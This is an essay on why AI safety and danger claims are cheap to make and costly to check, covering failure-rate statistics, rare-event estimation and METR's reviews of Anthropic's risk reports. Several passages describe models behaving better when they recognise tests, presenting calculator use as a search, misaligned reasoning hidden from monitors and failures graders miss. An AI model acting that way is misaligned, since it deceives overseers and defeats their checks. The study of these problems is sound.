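# The cost asymmetry between making and refuting claims about AI safety

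## What it costs to make a claim about AI safety and what it costs to check one

Governments, academics, campaigners, journalists and artificial intelligence (AI) companies all publish statements about how much harm AI systems could do. A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or a company's handling of it, keeps some risk low. A danger claim is a statement that an AI system can do, has done or will do serious harm. The claimant is whoever makes the statement, the checker is whoever tries to find out whether it is true, and the audience is everyone who has to decide what to do about it, including customers, insurers and legislators. A claim of either kind can take a minute to write, but checking it can take months of skilled work and require information that only the claimant has.

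In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the card's summary, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low". To check this rating, an outsider would first need to know how probable and how severe a harm Anthropic means by "low". The reasoning is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the argument about misalignment takes about sixty pages and rests on eight numbered claims. One of them is that existing safeguards would probably stop most harm from misaligned behaviour during internal use. To test that claim, the outsider would need logs of how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, and a measure of how often the monitors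 miss things. Another part of the argument concerns the particular training processes behind the models, so the outsider would also need the training records. Anthropic also redacted parts of the published report.

The danger claim was made on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had reported new findings that affect how secure some of today's encryption is (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said that questions about who made the discovery, and why the details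 were secret, were "for NSA". To check the claim, someone would need the name of the algorithm, the method of attack, an estimate of the computing power it takes and a cryptographer able to follow it. The first three are secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim, however much they spend. The US agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but that reassurance rests on the same secret evidence.

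The NSA's warning is hard to check mainly because the details are secret, and less because the subject is difficult. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on a newer family of encryption methods. Matishak and Martin note that the company showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government first, then released them for anyone to scrutinise. Experts promptly objected that quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories. The agencies may have a good reason for silence, since details of an attack on encryption now in use could help attackers, but the audience still can't check their claim.

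### Brandolini's law and the argument against it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a television debate between former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. The remark became known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had made the same complaint in 1845, writing that opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing it to be incomplete took long and dry dissertations.

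Brandolini's law puts the ratio at an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, but Brandolini had not measured it. The Effectiviology newsletter's *Brandolini's Law* treats the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version, that bullshit *often* takes more energy to refute than to create. The ratio varies widely from case to case. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a Covid-19 video that Yates estimated had taken 15 minutes to make, which at eight working hours a day is about 96 to 1. But a mathematician may need only minutes to dismiss a false proof that took its author years. "Bullshit" is also the wrong word for much of what people say about AI. Many of the people making claims are careful and sincere, though their sincerity doesn't make the claims easier to check.

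The writer Elliot Temple thinks the asymmetry runs the other way, and that criticism is easier than proof because it needs only one error, while proof has to deal with every possibility. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Temple calls an argument decisive if accepting it while rejecting its conclusion would be a contradiction. Praise is almost never decisive, since an aircraft with many good features can still crash because of one mistake in the engine. Criticism often is, since a single white raven contradicts "all ravens are black", a statement that even a million black ravens would not prove.

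The entry *Brandolini's Law* in an online dictionary of Temple's philosophy uses this against Brandolini's law. It says people find the law plausible because they picture an argument as a points score, in which a critic must cancel every point the claimant has scored. Temple holds that an unsupported claim scores no points, and that "Source?" is a complete reply to it. The entry concedes that critics don't always have a clear counter-example, and that a liar who invents sources can force a critic to do real research.

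Commenters on *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* objected that criticisms can also be mistaken. Observers once reported canals on Mars, and a few laboratories reported cold fusion. Errors like these are why scientists repeat experiments. Temple answered that "decisive" means good enough to settle a question for now, though the answer may later be revised. That seems logically right, but someone still has to do the laborious part, which is establishing that the raven is white.

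Asking "Source?" is also not enough when the audience has to act. Journalists in effect put that question to Whitehouse and were told it was one for the NSA. With very little effort, they had shown that the public has no independent grounds for believing the claim, but they had not learned whether the encryption is weak. That is enough for a debater, but a company deciding whether to replace its hardware needs to know more, because an unsupported warning may still be true.

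### Four separate costs

Brandolini and Temple are mostly describing different kinds of effort, and their disagreement shrinks when we separate four of them: making a claim, finding out whether it is true, getting a correction heard, and getting anyone to act on it.

A small correction shows how little effort it takes to word a claim about risk. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) first described alignment risk as "low" in the summary. On 25 June the company changed this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. By September it had deliberately changed its assessment to "low". The original mismatch is the sort of error Temple has in mind. Any reader comparing both parts of the June document could have caught it in minutes, but that wouldn't have shown how large the risk is.

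Finding out whether a claim is true is partly a matter of careful reading. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, lists the steps for scientific papers. The checker has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods and keep track of the limitations. Ma thinks prose makes all this harder because the author turns a network of claims and evidence into linear text, and each reader has to reconstruct the network. Ma proposes that authors also publish a structured map of the claims and evidence alongside the paper.

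For AI systems, reading is rarely enough, and checkers use several kinds of test:

- An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of hacking exercises with a score at the end.
- Red teaming is the search for failures by deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. It has no fixed list of questions, and the tester follows whatever seems to work.
- Replication means repeating a test to see whether the reported result holds.
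- An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information.

The last definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which separates verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it) and calls for auditors to do both. The cost of any of these depends on the claim's wording, since showing that a failure is rare takes far more trials than showing that it can happen. It also depends on finding someone qualified, and auditors are scarce.

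*Getting the correction heard.* Yates's three days included phoning experts, transcribing the interviews and writing something people would want to read. Much of that work was meant to reach an audience and had little to do with discovering the truth. In a worse example from medicine, Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it, Wakefield lost his medical licence and decades of research found no link, but many people still believe there is one. Claims about AI also spread quickly. The encryption warning had reached general readers by 3 December, through an Associated Press story that ran as Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026). If the warning turns out to be overstated, whoever corrects it will have to get the same readers' attention again.

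Critics of the food researcher Brian Wansink easily spotted many elementary errors, then put far more effort into persuading people in authority to act on them. Claimants can also struggle to get people to act. Britain's timetable calls for the highest-priority computer systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030, and Martin quotes Whitehouse complaining that some people treat the dates as "more optional than they were intended to be".

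Temple can be right that one flaw defeats an argument and that a competent critic may find it quickly. Brandolini can also be right that refuting a claim thoroughly enough to change a belief or a decision takes far more work than making it. Neither has shown that the ratio between the work of refuting a claim and the work of making it is fixed.

Claimants can also make their claims easier to check. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) deals with software that designs an object and then declares it optimal, meaning that no better one exists. Anyone can confirm that the object works, but confirming that it is optimal requires a proof, which the usual software doesn't produce. When the researchers made their own system supply proofs, all 121 of its optimality claims held up. The proof files ran to megabytes, and checking them took a small multiple of the original solving time. "The obstacle is not cost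 but defaults," the researchers conclude. Few claims about AI safety are precise enough for such a proof, but the example shows that a claim can be hard to check merely because the claimant didn't save the evidence.

Even when machines do the checking, some human work remains. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) uses a simple model of mathematics to show this. Software can now certify that a proof is valid, but an expert must still judge whether the certified statement means what people take it to mean. If generating one certified claim costs *g*, a budget *B* buys at most *B/g* claims. If auditing a claim takes *a* hours of expert time and *H* hours are available, experts can audit at most *H/a* of them. The paper cites a cost below $2,000 per problem. At $2,000, a hypothetical budget of $1 million buys 500 claims. If an audit takes 20 hours and experts have 1,000 hours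 available, also hypothetical figures, they can audit 50. Halving *g* raises the number of claims to 1,000, but experts can still audit only 50. Eventually, readers can't tell from the certificate whether anyone competent has examined the claim. Most questions in safety testing have no equivalent of a proof checker, so the strain on expert time there is probably worse.

### What is cheap about a system card

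Some of developers' safety claims are very expensive to produce. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested it for biological, cyber and alignment risks, among others, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests of how far the model could automate AI research. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

The conclusion, though, can be repeated without the work that supports it. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, restated in one sentence that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low and referred readers to the August report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" allowed the company to offer Fable to everyone. A developer that had run no tests could publish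 the same sentence. Asserting a conclusion takes almost no effort when nobody else can see the evidence or has a right to demand it. The same is true of claims about danger. The NSA may have a thorough classified analysis behind its warning, but someone with only a hunch could have issued a similar one.

Brundage and colleagues describe the commercial result as adverse selection, in which poor products drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. Careful developers pay for safety work, while less careful ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". They write that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results, so it is seldom enough to tell the two kinds of developer apart.

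### Why too few people check

A published refutation is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and the checker can't easily charge the people who benefit. To illustrate a common situation, suppose that checking a safety claim costs $200,000 and that 1,000 businesses would each gain $1,000 from knowing the answer. Together they would gain $1 million, five times the cost, but no single business has reason to pay for the check alone. In general, a check is worth making when its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost, but a checker acting alone will make it only if their own benefit does.

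Businesses that can't rely on someone else's check may each do their own, which wastes money in a different way. Ma points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. In the invented example, 1,000 private checks would cost $200 million. Brundage and colleagues say the same of companies and government agencies that buy AI systems, and argue that a shared independent audit would spare each of them from evaluating the system alone.

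Some people check anyway, for reputation, for subscribers or because they think it matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes long reviews of new system cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card two days after the models came out, under section headings that include "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". This work is useful, and Temple says it is the kind that takes few resources. An outsider can attack the document's reasoning but can't rerun the internal tests or read the monitoring logs. The developer already has both and could check its own claim with fewer resources than anyone else would need, but it also has the most to lose from a bad answer.

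## How the wording of a claim sets the cost of checking it

A developer can write "never" as easily as "rarely", but the choice largely determines how much a checker will have to spend. If the claim is that a chatbot never gives users a recipe for chlorine gas, a single reply containing one refutes it. That reply doesn't refute the claim that the chatbot *rarely* does so. To test that claim, a checker needs thousands of replies and a threshold for what counts as "rarely".

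### What would confirm or refute a claim

The claim that a model "never does X" covers every prompt and every reply, including those nobody has tried, so one counterexample refutes it and no number of passed tests can prove it. Sometimes repeating a request is enough to find a counterexample, because language models choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even for the safest of the five models, the share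 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

One example proves the claim that a model can do X, but no finite search can refute it, since the next prompt might succeed. The claim is the exact denial of "it never does X", so the same test applies to a danger claim and the opposing safety claim. Testing can't disprove a campaigner's claim, made without an example, that a model can help build a weapon, or prove a developer's claim that it never will. Finding an example may take an expert search, but others can often repeat it quickly.

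An example doesn't show how often something happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that finding an input that triggers a failure in red teaming doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A journalist who moves from "it did this" to "it does this all the time" has made a new claim that needs new evidence.

Checking a claim that a model "does X less than once in N uses" requires a sample, whether the checker hopes to confirm or refute it. It also requires a definition of "use", because the failure rate depends on what is counted. If one message in a million fails, someone who sends 10,000 messages a year has about a 1% chance of encountering a failure that year.

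A claim that "the risk is low", such as Anthropic's, can't be tested until someone sets a threshold for "low". Engineers who certify safety-critical software have had to set such thresholds. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) defines "ultrareliability" as fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, and "low reliability" as more than one in 1,000 hours. Even with a threshold, nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes by letting them happen repeatedly, so a checker has to break the claim into parts that can be tested, such as how often a monitor misses sabotage.

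### The price of a failure-free record

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, wrongly deletes files in fewer than one run in 100. A run is one attempt at one test task. A checker tries *n* runs and sees no wrongful deletion. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of that clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The checker wants enough runs to push this probability down to 5%, so that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would seldom pass by luck:

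(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The "95% confidence" in the resulting bound describes how often the test would catch a bad system, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

Finding a failure takes fewer runs than ruling one out. If the failure rate is *p*, the first failure comes after 1/*p* runs on average, a third of the failure-free runs needed to rule out a rate that high.

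Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs standard tests on AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. That is an average of $1.84 per run, though the price varies enormously with the task and the model.

| Failure rate (*p*) | Clean runs needed to show the rate is below *p* | Cost | Average runs to a first failure if the rate is *p* | Cost |
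|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 | 100 | $184 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $55,000 | 10,000 | $18,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $5.5 million | 1 million | $1.84 million |

A claim that is ten times stronger costs ten times as much to check. If a developer writes "low" and would accept any of these three rates as its meaning, checking the claim could cost anywhere from $550 to $5.5 million.

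These run counts are also minimums, because they assume that no run fails. With one failure, the checker needs about 4.7/*p* runs in total to support the same bound, and with two, about 6.3/*p*. Even an honest developer can easily see a failure, since a system whose true failure rate is half the claimed limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/*p* runs without one. The checker should also decide in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

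Even the most demanding bound in the table is loose for a popular product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. The same traffic would supply three million trials in under two minutes, but the logs are private and real users would suffer the failures.

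### What can spoil a clean record

The calculation treats runs as independent, like coin tosses, but tests often repeat a small set of prompts. Suppose a checker buys 30,000 runs by trying 300 prompts 100 times each, and every prompt either always causes the failure or never does. The repeats add nothing, so the checker has only 300 independent observations and has paid $55,000 for a bound that was available for $550. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, but the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When they had another model reword the question, with no attempt at trickery, one version raised the estimate to 19%, which three million harmless answers to the original wording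 would not have revealed.

Test conditions also have to match real use. Models can often tell the difference. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled traditional test material as an evaluation almost 100% of the time, and real conversations 5.4% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good test results won't carry over to real use. To address this, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations.

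The simulation still badly underestimated one behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but after release the rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. Across all the behaviours they tracked, the typical error was only about 1.5-fold. Hostile users are a harder problem because they look for the conditions under which a system fails, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to them.

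Finally, a test counts only the failures its grader recognises. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the observed rate is half the true rate and the checker needs twice as many runs, about 6/*p*. False alarms also add work, because a person has to review each one. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will produce about 30 false alarms in a test of 30,000. Having people read every run is impractical for the largest tests. At one minute per run, three million runs would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Checkers therefore use other models as graders, which Angell and colleagues admit are fallible. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm in ways its grader doesn't notice. More runs wouldn't help in that case, because the grader would still miss those failures.

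### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli did the same arithmetic for software with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait on average 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways round the problem. One was to extrapolate from the pace at which testers find and fix bugs, but in their examples just finding the last necessary bug took between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. A tester could check each version with about 3,000 clean runs, but Butler and Finelli argued that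 no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of several safeguards is relying on the same assumption. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show their reliability on deaths and injuries. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes one of their examples. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths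 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That mileage alone doesn't meet the RAND standard, which also requires a record without deaths. Waymo instead claims that its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions. It also collected the miles on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before releasing its cars to consumers.

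One objection to the RAND calculation is that it assumes the checker knows nothing beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, one contributor argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and that test miles should add to whatever confidence those precautions justify. Counting earlier evidence in this way can save a lot of testing. Suppose a checker believes that a system fails either once in a million runs or once in 1,000. If the two rates seem equally likely at first, about 4,600 runs without a failure would bring the chance of the worse rate down to 1%. If earlier evidence had already reduced that chance to 10%, about 2,400 would be enough. But someone then has to check the earlier evidence, and the contributor still sees people claiming great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

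### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more samples than showing that it is below a given limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million ordinary samples. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples with no failures. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to make failures more frequent during a test and then correct the estimate for the increase.

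Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers using a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully one time in ten, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original. In 500 samples the checker would expect 50 harmful answers, giving an estimate for the original of 50/500 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

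Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to fail more often, and have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their rarest events, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the training. Liu and colleagues don't retrain the model. They pause it partway through its answers, drop some of those that seem unlikely to end in a failure, and continue several copies of those that seem to be heading towards one. They then adjust how much each answer counts to keep the estimate unbiased.

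All three methods estimate what happens after a fixed prompt, so they don't by themselves measure how often users will send prompts that cause trouble. They also require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial systems. Yang and colleagues tested theirs only on small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, because they needed reliable reference rates to check their estimates against.

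To account for variation between prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, fit a trend to the ten worst, and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in real use.

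An outsider with only the public interface has fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that draw the most extreme responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have applied it only to excessively long and repetitive output, which is easy to score automatically. They warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

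Outsiders can also copy OpenAI's simulation using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In OpenAI's comparison, predictions from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. Neither version can reliably measure very rare events, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

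### Claims that come with a proof

In mathematics the imbalance can be reversed, with a claim that is very hard to prove but easy to check. With the proof-checking program Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language and the program confirms that each one follows from the rules, so a reader needn't trust the author or know how the author found the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, with a version for Lean. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about the limits of algebraic computation since the late 1970s. Experts still have to interpret the formal statement, but they don't have to repeat the search for a proof.

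A proof can also establish that something never happens, which testing can't, because a proof covers every case at once. A proof of VP ≠ VNP would rule out every efficient method of a certain kind, including methods nobody has thought of. To get the same assurance about an AI system, someone would have to express both the claim and the system in mathematics.

Claims about what a language model will say mostly can't be formally proved. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues write in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that existing methods of formal verification don't readily apply, because there are so many possible inputs and outputs, the replies are partly random, and harmful replies may be very rare. Yang and colleagues calculate that even GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs that are only ten tokens (words or pieces of words)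 long. There is also no formula for "harmful". Nazeri and colleagues leave that judgement to a separate classifier or a human moderator, so their proofs are only as reliable as those labels.

The researchers can, however, prove a claim of danger. A model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, so they search for harmful replies to a fixed prompt and add up their probabilities. If they find three, with probabilities of two, one and one in a million, the chance of a harmful reply is at least four in a million. The search may be long and may miss many harmful replies, but the total is still a valid minimum. Anyone with the model and the list of replies can recalculate it without repeating the search. A matching proof of safety would have to show that nearly all the possible replies are harmless.

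Safety claims about the ordinary software around a model are better candidates for proof. A developer might prove that an agent's control program never sends a payment without a recorded human approval, or never writes outside a given folder. The proof would cover the program as written, but it wouldn't help if an operator installed the program wrongly or the person approving payments had stopped reading the requests.

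Some useful claims take even less work to check. To support "the model we tested is the model we released", a developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the tested model's file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing it with the released model's hash takes seconds, but the match only supports the claim if someone the audience trusts calculates the second hash from the copy in use.

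## Safety claims in developers' system cards and risk reports

Comparing two hashes settles one narrow claim, but developers make most of their broader claims in long documents that mix test results with judgement. A system card usually covers one model. In a risk report, a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level, so the report has to cover the company's safeguards as well as what the models can do. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first risk report under a new version of its safety policy, and rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. One was automated research and development (R&D), rated "very low", in which AI models take over the work of scientists and engineers and progress becomes dangerously fast.

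METR, an independent evaluator, published its assessment of the argument in May as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR had seen material that the public hadn't, so its review also shows where an ordinary reader would have been unable to check the argument.

### From the threat to "very low"

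Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable Anthropic model covered by the report, scored so highly on most of the company's tests of unaided research that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task.

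| Step | What Anthropic published | What a reader of the report could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI could automate R&D in important fields. AI research serves as an early proxy for the others. | Any evidence that AI research would be automated before, say, biology |
| Test | A survey of 16 staff | The full questionnaire, and how long each person had used the model |
| Result | No participant believed that the model met the threshold | That one of the 16 never directly answered the question |
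| Threshold | Replacing an entry-level researcher | That the question allowed only "modest" improvements to the scaffold |
| Inference | A model that is not close to fully automating research poses little risk of this kind | Nothing: anyone can read this step and dispute it |
| Conclusion | The risk is "very low" | Anthropic's internal review of the report, and the details of its monitoring for faster research |

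METR disputed the inference, which it could have done without any special access. It argued that even short of full automation, AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously and bring on the dangers Anthropic had described. For example, they might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only chose the direction of research. METR also thought AI research was probably a reasonable early proxy for other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this, preferably with data comparing the fields.

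The faults in the survey were harder for outsiders to see. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would choose the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the staff thought the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

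Five of the 16 had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and explained that, when it followed up, these employees either had been judging a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five never gave a direct answer at follow-up, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't say.

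Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also bias the result, since an employee may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The questionnaire was also leading, with one table asking about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the selective follow-up, the leading wording and the small sample to be minor problems. By the formula for failure-free runs, 15 matching answers from a random sample would still be consistent with about 18% of the staff disagreeing.

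METR's larger worry was that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It had learned this from its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that self-reports like these can be badly wrong, which matters when they are the main evidence. It gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated AI, since the programmers in the trial overrated it.

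### Right, but not on the evidence offered

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the original report to go on. It changed its mind because of two later pieces of evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and the model had been publicly available for months without credible reports of it automating any important field. Neither was available in full when Anthropic first published the rating. The claim was probably true in February, but readers at the time had no good way to tell from the report.

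Public use gives an evaluator a check that takes little effort, because thousands of customers can notice what a model does. This check isn't available for models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as somewhat more capable than the company's best released model at the time. Customers could not have noticed if Model 2 had started to automate research.

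METR needed a lot of private material to do its review. Anthropic gave it a supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR also drew on what it had seen during an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of another report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also sent examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made. METR found that this extra information lowered its estimate of the risk, but not enough to support "very low" without evidence from outside the company.

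METR began its review on 6 March, when the supplement arrived. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, about ten weeks after the risk report came out. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report's argument nor METR's verdict applied to it.

METR wrote one version of its review for the report as Anthropic had written it and another for the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee hadn't directly answered the main question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements. These corrections would remove one significant issue and one minor issue from METR's list, but they wouldn't make the survey better evidence. METR's overall judgement was the same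 in both versions.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. It also had the right to remove information before publication, but removed none. A reader who sees only published reviews might reasonably wonder whether others were blocked. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which was a partial safeguard because people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Anthropic also allowed the publication of a review that called its evidence inadequate. METR said it wanted future companies to have only the right to redact.

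### Kinder reviews, and slower ones

METR had been more favourable in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's first attempt at such a document. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of harmful acts that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted text, an internal critique, sample test data, and written and spoken answers from staff. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and found the evidence rigorous enough overall. METR's main reservation was that Claude Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

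That review also did more to improve the document, because it took place before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic had dealt with many of these, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Readers got the improved argument and the remaining objections on the same day, whereas in the R&D case they had only the weaker argument for ten weeks.

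In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and suspected that the model might have behaved better in tests because it could tell they were tests. METR also found mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. As with the R&D report, it said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

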